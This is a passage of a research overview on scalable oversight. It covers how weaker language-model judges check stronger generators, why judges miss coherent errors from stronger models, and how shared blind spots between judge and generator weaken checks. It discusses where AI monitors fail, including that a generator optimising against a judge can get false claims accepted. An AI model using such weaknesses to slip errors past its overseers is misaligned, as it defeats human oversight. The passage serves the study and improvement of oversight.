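# How a weaker AI model's ability affects its oversight of a stronger one

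## What it means for a weaker model to oversee a stronger one

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. In much of the current research, one language model checks another. The *generator* is the model whose answers or actions need checking, and a *judge* is a model that gives a verdict on them. An *overseer* is a judge that is weaker than the generator it checks. The *capability gap* is how much better the generator is than the judge, which researchers measure by the share of problems each model solves, by model size, or by a rating like those used in chess. No stronger model exists to check the most capable one, so plans to have AI supervise AI eventually depend on overseers.

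*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its year, wrote a step-by-step proof for a problem on the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters, then had to mark each step right or wrong without an answer key. At one step, Gemini claimed that an equation held in general, though it had proved it for only one input. The human graders noticed the error, but Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct and did not mention it.

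The overseer could get this right without solving the olympiad problem. It only had to detect that an argument for one value does not prove the claim for all values. Most of the hope for weak overseers depends on such checks being much easier than solving the problem.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Jason Wei (2025) collects examples like this one in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, add the factoring of large numbers, where finding the prime factors is hard but multiplying them is trivial. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution to a reasoning problem as a path of deductions from a starting point to a goal. The solver has to find a whole path that stays consistent to the end, while the checker only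 needs to test whether each link in a given path holds.

Checking facts is different because there is no chain of reasoning to follow. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare it to the gap between recalling a name and picking it from a list. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish an aesthetic version of the gap, in which a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but can't match it. Nobody can measure that version well, because there is no agreed right answer.

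Checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a second, but a trial of it would take years. The difficulty of checking sometimes depends on what comes with the answer. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but a checker who receives only the product and must confirm that it has exactly two prime factors has to factor it, which is hard. The check is easy if the checker also receives the factors.

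An overseer's knowledge can also be out of date even when its own answers are current. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer, but as judges they still accepted the old one as well. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that logic and mathematics problems are easier to verify than problems of factual recall.

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an ideal checker's verdicts must track the truth, running it must take far less computation than producing an answer, and a generator trained against it must not be able to get false claims accepted. Such checkers exist today only in formal domains, where proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games fill this role. They can be very weak in every other respect. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude worked largely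 on its own for 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem in the programming language Lean. Lean's checker can verify whether every step follows, but it has no mathematical ability beyond this. A language model acting as judge offers no such assurance, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* holds that every substitute for a formal checker, including these judges, fails when a generator optimises against it hard enough.

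Most evidence that checking is easier than solving compares how well a model checks answers with how well the same model solves problems. To oversee a stronger model, a weaker one needs checking to be easier by enough to make up for the gap in capability. Whether it is easier by that much is a separate empirical question.

### Three properties that share the name "faithfulness"

Researchers use "faithful" to mean different things when they describe judges, answers and reasoning, so separate names help. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two of these meanings. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it, while in work on reasoning models, an explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

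*Evaluator fidelity* is how closely a judge's verdicts match what is true of the output. Researchers often have only human opinion to compare the verdicts with. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement with legal experts' assessments of quality. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also scores judges against human judgments, on basic quality and security tasks where a few fairly small models did well. Agreement with people is a reasonable stand-in for truth as long as the people are right, but a judge that repeats their mistakes is also scored as correct.

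*Groundedness* means that a source supports every claim in an output, whether or not the source is right. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes claims that are true but unsupported and claims that are supported but false. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of answers about long documents, requires a response to rely on the given document even where outside knowledge conflicts with it.

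*Reasoning faithfulness* means that a model's stated reasoning reflects and supports the way it reached its answer. Stated reasoning can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

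*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that distinguishes whether an answer is true, whether the cited document supports it, and whether the model got the answer from that document. A model has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the other praising Berlin's night-life. Asked for the capital, it answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, which supports the answer. If it cited the night-life document instead, the answer would still be true, but the citation would not support it. Even when the model cites the first document, it may have produced the answer from its training and added a matching citation afterward. The citation would then misreport where the answer came from, but the printed text would be the same. In their experiment, Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations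 were added after the fact in this way.

If the first document were instead a 1980 almanac that gives the capital as Bonn, a model that answers "Bonn" today would be grounded but wrong. A judge that accepts the answer has high fidelity if its job was to check the answer against the almanac, but has failed if its job was to say whether the answer is true. A judge's measured accuracy therefore depends on which job it had.

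When an overseer explains why it accepted an answer, the explanation may have little to do with what produced the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which model judges agreed more with people after writing out their reasons, but notes that none of those studies tested whether the reasons were faithful to how the judges reached their verdicts.

### Measuring a judge's verdicts

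Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 80% accurate, even though it catches none of the 20 errors it was meant to find.

To expose this, researchers split accuracy in two:

- true positive rate = correct outputs accepted ÷ all correct outputs
- true negative rate = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

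Macro-F1 addresses the same problem differently. It averages the judge's F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it), so it is low if either is low. The judge that accepts everything has a precision of 80% and a recall of 100% for "correct", which gives an F1 of 89%. Its F1 for "incorrect" is zero, so its macro-F1 is 44%.

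Compare a second judge that accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 44% |
| Accepts 64 of 80, rejects 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |

Raw accuracy does not distinguish these two judges. The second judge's macro-F1 is lower than its balanced accuracy because half of the 32 answers it rejected were correct, and such mistakes barely lower balanced accuracy when few answers are wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a real automated judge that looks for contradictions in answers about images. The judge scored an F1 of 86.3 on answers without a contradiction and 70.1 on answers with one, for a macro-F1 of 78.2, and more than a third of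 the answers it flagged had no contradiction.

Davidson and colleagues correct scores in another way, by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. This leaves the first judge in the example above with zero. They also warn that a judge's score depends on which wrong answers it sees, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A stronger generator's mistakes are presumably more often plausible ones, like "London".

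These corrections are less common than they should be. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that the established benchmarks for judges still use raw agreement as their headline number.

The olympiad study shows how much the choice matters. Pandit and colleagues had experts label 1,860 proof steps, 1,080 of them correct. On these steps, Seed-OSS-36B, the overseer that missed the false generalisation, had a balanced accuracy of 66.8% and a "balanced F1" of 53.1%. (Balanced F1, which differs from macro-F1, is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates.) Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps but rejected only about 37% of the wrong ones. Its raw accuracy would still be about 72%, which would hide how many wrong steps it accepted.

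The same arithmetic applies to a more hopeful result in that study. Pandit and colleagues also had three leading models grade their own proofs, and found that on nearly every problem a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They suggest that judges may therefore not need to be as powerful as the generators they check. But a judge that accepts every step grades only the correct steps correctly, so the two shares are equal even though it catches no errors. To score higher, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The result is evidence that the models caught errors, but the test is easy to pass, and the models graded only their own proofs.

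### Studying the problem ahead of time

Measures like these need someone who knows the right answer. There may be no such person in the situation that worries people most, where a system outperforms every available expert. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed practising for that situation on existing models. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, had been trained on a great deal of medical text and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. The challenge was for people who knew less medicine than the model to get its best advice and to know whether they had succeeded.

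Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between people who are less capable than it at some task and people who are more capable. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, and the experts' work is the standard for success. For instance, people who cannot code might supervise a coding model, or people with one language and a dictionary might supervise a translator. A commenter on Cotra's post objected that such projects would tend to produce work that looks good to the supervisors but isn't. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for and that experts should stay out of the training process entirely. Sandwiching can at least detect this failure, because the final test does not rely on the supervisors' judgment.

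Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions across many subjects. Others covered 5,000-word stories from a set called QuALITY, and for these participants had five minutes per question so that they could not read the whole story.

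| Share of questions correct | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. Later researchers reanalysed this comparison. The participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the assistant. Some asked it whether each answer choice was true or false, resetting the conversation between questions, to see whether it contradicted itself. For questions about stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

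The experiment was small, and in several ways easier than the real problem. It used 100 questions per condition and ten participants, two of whom Bowman and colleagues excluded for doing too well without help. A stored answer key took the place of the experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People supervising a superhuman system couldn't count on that feedback. The assistant also made participants more confident, sometimes wrongly. The group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but it was right on 81% of them. Some participants accepted false claims because the assistant made them sound plausible.

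Since then, much of this research has replaced the people with small models. In a LessWrong post, a researcher who signs as Ansh describes using a weaker language model "as a proxy for a human" in sandwiching experiments, with known answers held back for scoring. The stronger model still sits between a less capable overseer and a source of correct answers. Many tests of debate and consultancy also use a weaker model to judge arguments made by strong models. Replacing people with models allows much larger experiments. Zhou and colleagues drew on more than 4,400 problems and had each of 15 models judge answers from all 15, which would be impractical with paid participants.

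A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a human overseer. Ansh notes that the weaker model must at least be competent enough to follow basic instructions, which kept the capability gap in early experiments narrow. A small model may also have different blind spots from a person. Bowman's participants grew wary of the assistant's arithmetic after watching it go wrong, but a small model that judges each answer in a fresh conversation has no such experience. These experiments are therefore direct evidence about small models as overseers, and more indirect evidence about people.

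## How verdicts depend on the judge, the generator and the task

A judge's accuracy depends on its own ability, the model it checks and the problem. Most studies vary only one of these, but Zhou and colleagues varied all three. Their experiment gives the clearest evidence of how a judge's verdicts change as the capability gap grows.

The study used 15 models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both a generator and a judge. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight of mathematics problems from grade school to olympiad level, one of college-level exam questions, and three of logical or scientific reasoning. A judge saw a problem and one complete solution, without an answer key. It wrote out its reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

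Each model also tried to solve each problem 64 times. The share of correct attempts is the model's pass rate on that problem, and its average pass rate over a whole set of problems is its solving ability. The difficulty of a problem x is the average pass rate of all the models on it:

d(x) = (pass rate of model 1 on x + … + pass rate of model 15 on x) ÷ 15

Although d(x) is called difficulty, a higher value means an easier problem. On average, the models solve a problem with d(x) = 0.9 nine times in ten, and one with d(x) = 0.1 once in ten. Difficulty is relative to these 15 models, so a problem that is hard for them may be easy for a newer model.

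Zhou and colleagues picked eight solutions to be judged for each generator and problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible. They measured the true positive rate and the true negative rate separately and found that the two depended on different factors.

### Why judges reject correct answers to hard problems

The judges accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems, in all three domains and across model families. The share of incorrect solutions they rejected (the true negative rate) showed no such trend, though one might expect errors to be harder to spot in hard problems.

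The judges' written reasoning suggests why. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers, without being told to. On an easy problem, its own answer is usually right, so it agrees with a correct solution. On a hard problem, its own answer is often wrong, and it rejects a correct solution for disagreeing. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for solving mistakes in GPT-4o's reasoning. It found them in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, so this explanation does not cover most of the wrongful rejections.

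A judge that compares answers in this way can reject a wrong solution without understanding what is wrong with it. If the answer is an open-ended number and the judge and the generator both get the problem wrong, they will usually reach different numbers, so the judge will correctly reject the solution because it doesn't match the judge's own wrong answer. This would help explain why the true negative rate holds up on hard problems.

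When a question has few possible answers, a judge that gets it wrong can do worse than chance. Suppose there are three options, and the judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only solutions that match its pick. It rejects every correct solution, so its true positive rate is 0%. When the generator is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong option half the time, so the judge accepts half of the errors and its true negative rate is 50%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on the hard reasoning questions, some of which had three options, and they explain them this way.

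They also tested two models in a mode that produces long reasoning before the verdict, as most leading models now do. On easier problems, these judges caught more errors and accepted more correct solutions. The finding that difficulty doesn't affect error detection may therefore apply only to judges that answer without long reasoning.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

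The generator's ability had the opposite effect. It made little difference to how often judges accepted correct solutions, which was mostly above 70% and close to 100% for the strongest generators. But judges caught far fewer errors when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger models' errors did not come from a harder set of problems.

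Zhou and colleagues traced the drop to a change in the kind of error generators make. A weak generator contradicts itself, gets basic arithmetic wrong or stops before giving an answer, and a judge can notice any of these without knowing how to solve the problem. A strong generator might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake, so that every later step fits the ones before it. They used a model to classify nearly 99,000 wrong solutions and found that the easily noticed errors became steadily rarer as generators improved.

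Plausible errors were also harder to detect in other experiments. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model checked wrong answers that it had not written. Its sensitivity, a score that is 0 for a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, was 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question, 3.07 for answers that were easy to rule out and 2.57 for answers that were hard to rule out. Sensitivity was only 1.78 for the model's own mistakes, which were presumably the most plausible to it.

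Pandit and colleagues' study of olympiad proofs shows a similar pattern among much stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged proofs by all three. Every judge found errors easiest to catch in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were harder to catch than GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct proofs.

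The drop from 68% to 17% probably overstates the effect of strength alone. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes. Some errors that seem well hidden may be ones the judge would have made too. Shared mistakes cannot fully explain the decline, since it appeared for nearly all the judges and in all three domains, but the size of any one drop reflects both causes. Long reasoning reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

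### Worse oversight with better results

A judge that catches fewer errors can still leave its user with better answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from any generator. One generator is right half the time, and the judge catches 80% of its errors. A stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the judge catches only 50% of its errors. For every 100 answers:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
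|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Correct answers accepted | 45 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 12% |

In general, if p is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, TPR is the true positive rate and TNR is the true negative rate:

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ [(1 − p)(1 − TNR) + p × TPR]

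In this example, oversight got worse with the stronger generator, but the accepted answers got better. The judge cut the error rate from 50% to 18% for the weaker generator, but only from 20% to 12% for the stronger one. Nearly all of the improvement in accepted answers came from the generator. The judge would have to get much worse, catching only 20% of errors, before the stronger generator's accepted answers were as bad as the weaker one's. Qwen2.5-72B caught even fewer, 17%, when it judged Qwen3-32B.

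Whether this matters depends on what the judge is for. The stronger generator is the better choice for someone who only wants good answers on average. But someone who relies on the judge to stop particular failures is less protected, because half of the errors now get through, and those are likely to be the coherent ones that a person reading the answer would also miss. The error rate among accepted answers doesn't show this loss of protection, because it falls as the generator improves.

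Zhou and colleagues directly measured the benefit of filtering. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Google's Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was 2.5 points. Filtering helped weak and mid-level generators most, because their errors were easy to remove and they still produced enough correct solutions.

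For the strongest generators, replacing GPT-4o as the judge with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference, but only because GPT-4o itself helped little. Neither judge raised the share of correct solutions by more than about 10 points. On the reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o did, but it was slightly worse overall because it also rejected more correct answers. Within this range of models, a better judge did not reliably compensate for a better generator.

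### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

An overseer will regularly face problems that it cannot solve but the generator might be able to. If the overseer had to be able to solve a problem to judge an answer to it, oversight would fail on these problems.

Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all problems, models' judging ability rose almost linearly with their solving ability. When the researchers grouped the problems by difficulty, this relationship held only for medium problems, which the average model solved 40 to 50% of the time and where the correlation was above 0.9.

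On hard problems, models that were better at solving were barely better at judging. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%, and in the other domains it was flat throughout. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged about equally well. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, meaning that a judge has to be quite good at solving such problems before its judging improves, and no model was good enough. The data are consistent with that interpretation, but the experiment was not able to test whether judging improves past the supposed threshold, because none of the 15 models got past it.

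On the easiest problems the relationship is flat for a different reason. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, so their solving scores were almost the same. But their balanced accuracies still differed by about 10 points, and one was clearly better at noticing subtle mistakes. An overseer can therefore solve nearly all the problems in a set and still miss a stronger model's errors on them.

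Judges seemed to need a minimum level of ability to check the olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues studied. Lower-ranked judges accepted more steps, both correct and wrong, and the worst passed almost every step. The reported scores for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. For GPT-5, both rates were close to 80% or higher. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve difficult mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some solving ability may be a precondition for checking.

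*Judging the Judges* (2024) had already found, on questions far easier than these, that error detection collapses first as judges get weaker. Outside mathematics, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* tested 37 models as judges on eight tasks, such as spotting harmful or untruthful answers. All but one of the models with up to 8 billion parameters fell short of the paper's accuracy threshold or failed to give verdicts in a usable format.

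A model's size is a poor guide to whether it can judge well enough, however. In the olympiad study, gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did far better than Llama-3.3-70B and also beat GPT-4.1, partly because it reasons at length. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high lifted its balanced F1 from 59.7% to 70.9%. Taking a majority vote over many low-effort judgments of each proof hardly helped.

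The comparisons above are between models, so they don't show whether a given judge does better on the questions it can solve. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 11 judges and 21 sets of questions. The initial results suggested that judges do. Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score for the verdict "correct" was 89% on exam questions it had answered correctly itself and 33% on those it had got wrong.

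Much of that difference comes from the judges' leniency and doesn't reflect better judgment. All 11 judges called too many answers correct, on average by between 11 and 22 percentage points. Leniency raises a judge's score wherever most answers are right, and the generators tend to be right on the questions the judge can solve.

Lin and colleagues therefore removed the influence of the generator's correctness. For each question, let G be whether the judge solved it, J whether the judge's verdict was right, and A whether the generator's answer was right. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation between solving and judging is

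r(G, J given A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] ÷ √[(1 − r(G, A)²)(1 − r(J, A)²)]

A value of 0 means that solving a question has no remaining linear link with judging it well. In 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset the value was below 0.3, and it never reached 0.5. Some of these values are unreliable, because the best judges failed so few of the grade-school mathematics questions that their success at solving them barely varied. But results on the exam questions also point to a weak link. Where Llama 3.1 405B had found the right answer and the generator had not, Llama still scored only around 60% as a judge, so it often failed to use its ability to solve a question when marking the generator's answer.

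They then gave each judge its own earlier answer to compare with. The average correlation rose by about 0.35, and most values exceeded 0.5. The judge's verdicts therefore depend more on its own solving ability, which can help or hurt. On the exam questions, the method improved the verdicts only of judges that solved more than half of the questions themselves. A judge below that level was mostly comparing correct answers with its own mistakes, the same problem Zhou and colleagues saw on hard problems. An overseer is more likely than other judges to be in that position.

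The finding that solving and judging are only loosely linked may not hold when a weaker model oversees a stronger one, because Lin and colleagues deliberately chose strong judges and weaker generators. A strong judge can often see that a weak model's answer is muddled without working out the right one. When the generator is stronger and its errors are coherent, knowing the right answer may matter more.

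In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found clearer evidence that models judge a task worse when they can't do it themselves. They planted errors in good answers. In one, they deleted the condition from a database command, so that it erased every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then revised each damaged answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment about the error and once without. They kept only the cases in which the revision made with the comment fixed the error and the other did not, so that a judge choosing between the two had one right choice.

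As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired version in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to repair the same error without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the comment to do so.

The gap shows that a model judges less well on tasks it cannot do itself. A single cause, such as a subtle error, may make both fixing and judging hard, and the experiment cannot separate this from a direct effect of ability. Still, the judge scored 72.2% on errors it had failed to fix by itself, which is far better than guessing. Seeing a repaired and an unrepaired version side by side evidently helps, but an overseer that sees only one answer cannot make this comparison.

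In the same study, verdicts also varied with the generator. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger judge, chose the repaired version 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the errors left in the second are ones Gemini 3 Flash could not find unaided, and they are presumably harder to see.

So a judge does not strictly need to be able to solve a problem to judge an answer to it. Pandit and colleagues found that models graded their own proofs better than they wrote them, which is weak evidence for this. The judge does need to notice the particular flaw in the answer. If it cannot solve the problem, it depends on flaws that are visible without a solution, and stronger generators leave fewer of those.

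### Judging is more than one ability

How judges rank by accuracy can change with the question they are asked. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems in which human graders had approved every step. In each, they had a model rewrite one step in the middle so that it no longer followed from the one before. They tested judges in two ways. In the first test, the judge saw the solution up to the altered step and said whether that step followed. In the second, it saw the whole solution and had to locate the error, if there was one. They also ran both tests on the unaltered solutions to count false alarms.

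| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps flagged | 94.7% | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 29.6% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
| Faulty step located exactly | 55.8% | 68.0% | 57.6% |
| Sound solutions wrongly flagged | 49.3% | 40.4% | 54.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best at detecting faulty steps but the worst at locating the errors in them. Part of its lead in detection came from a tendency to flag steps in general, since it also flagged nearly three in ten sound ones. In balanced accuracy, o4-mini came first at about 91% and DeepSeek-V3.1 last at about 83%. DeepSeek-V3.1's lead over o4-mini in detection was not statistically significant, and it trailed GPT-4.1 by less than two points in locating errors. o4-mini's lead in locating errors was much larger. A study that tested only detection, and only on faulty steps, would have recommended DeepSeek-V3.1 instead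 of o4-mini.

All three judges became less reliable when they had to search a whole solution for errors. Each falsely reported an error in at least 40% of the solutions that had none. An overseer reading a long answer has to search in the same way, because nobody tells it which step might be wrong. When the judges missed the exact step, they were often close, and 76% to 81% of the errors they reported were within two steps of the real one. They also tended to pick a step before the real error, perhaps because they stopped at the first one that looked suspicious.

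Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, after seeing what was missing, had set a reference rating of about 2.2. A model is an imperfect source for that reference, but with so much of the reasoning removed, it is hard to doubt that the judges' ratings were too high. The judges seem to have taken the reasoning to be more complete than it was because the remaining steps still read smoothly.

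In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both human readers and model judges found a missing premise harder to notice than a contradiction or an invented fact. The models' detection of omissions depended heavily on the prompt. They noticed 31% when asked to look for errors in general and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error to look for, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but the judges then wrongly reported omissions in half of the sound arguments. The prompt barely affected their detection of contradictions and invented facts.

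A judge's low score may reflect a poor prompt as well as limited ability. Mittal and Arike used only one prompt per task and say that this limits what their results prove about any model's ability. Doing well on planted contradictions also doesn't show that a judge will notice a missing case, which is a typical error of strong generators.

### When the judge and the generator share mistakes

So far, whether a judge catches an error has depended mainly on how the error looks. A judge can also miss an error because it would make the same one itself. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly could fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones, and they are much use for checking each other only in the second case.

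To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a score for how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The correction is needed because two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated and, for example, will both be right on 81% of questions if each is right 90% of the time.

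CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For multiple-choice questions, a model assigns a probability to each option. On one question, the observed agreement is the sum over all options of model 1's probability times model 2's probability. This is the chance that the two would choose the same option if each drew at random according to its own probabilities, and Goel and colleagues average it over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

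expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 ÷ (n − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option, if wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for models that agree as much as unrelated models would, and negative for models that agree less than that.

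Two models that are always certain and are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 65%, of questions if their answers were unrelated. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong. CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, which is the case that matters for a judge.

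Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, again without an answer key. They computed CAPA separately, from multiple-choice versions of the questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on the multiple-choice versions Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

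Accuracy explains part of the correlation, since a more accurate model earns better marks and also resembles a capable judge more. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found a correlation for all nine judges. The partial correlation was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four larger ones. The favouritism was therefore strongest in the small models, which would be the natural choice for cheap oversight. The evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

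The extreme case is a model that judges its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and separated three reasons for accepting a wrong answer: the judge may be lenient with all generators, the generator's errors may be convincing to all judges, or the judge may have made the error itself. The third had a separate effect, with the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Since the judge did not know which model had written the answer, this looks more like the same misconception recurring than favoritism toward its own work.

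Using a judge from another developer is a partial remedy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* finds that checking improves results less when the generator and judge produce more similar solutions, and that judges from a different model family often help more than judges from the same family. Models trained for reasoning could be more biased towards solutions like their own, which made them worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those from other families.

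The remedy may weaken as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, the rate at which two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This rate was higher for more accurate models, for models from the same developer and for models with the same underlying architecture.

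These comparisons are mostly between equally capable models, so they bear most directly on an overseer that is only slightly weaker than its generator. A much weaker overseer makes many mistakes that the generator does not share, but this helps little if it also cannot notice the generator's errors. Narrowing the capability gap lets the overseer understand more of what it reads, but also makes it more likely to share the generator's blind spots. Goel and colleagues found that differences between a weak and a strong model can also help in training.

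Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of fully independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

For k = 9 this gives 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, so no way of counting their votes could have produced the right verdict on those items. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

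Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" that grade work against a list of criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than their agreement with human raters would predict, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. The cause might be shared training or a tendency to read the criteria too literally. Disagreement among the human raters may also contribute, in which case some of the shared errors occurred where the right answer was in doubt.

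## Predicting success from the capability gap

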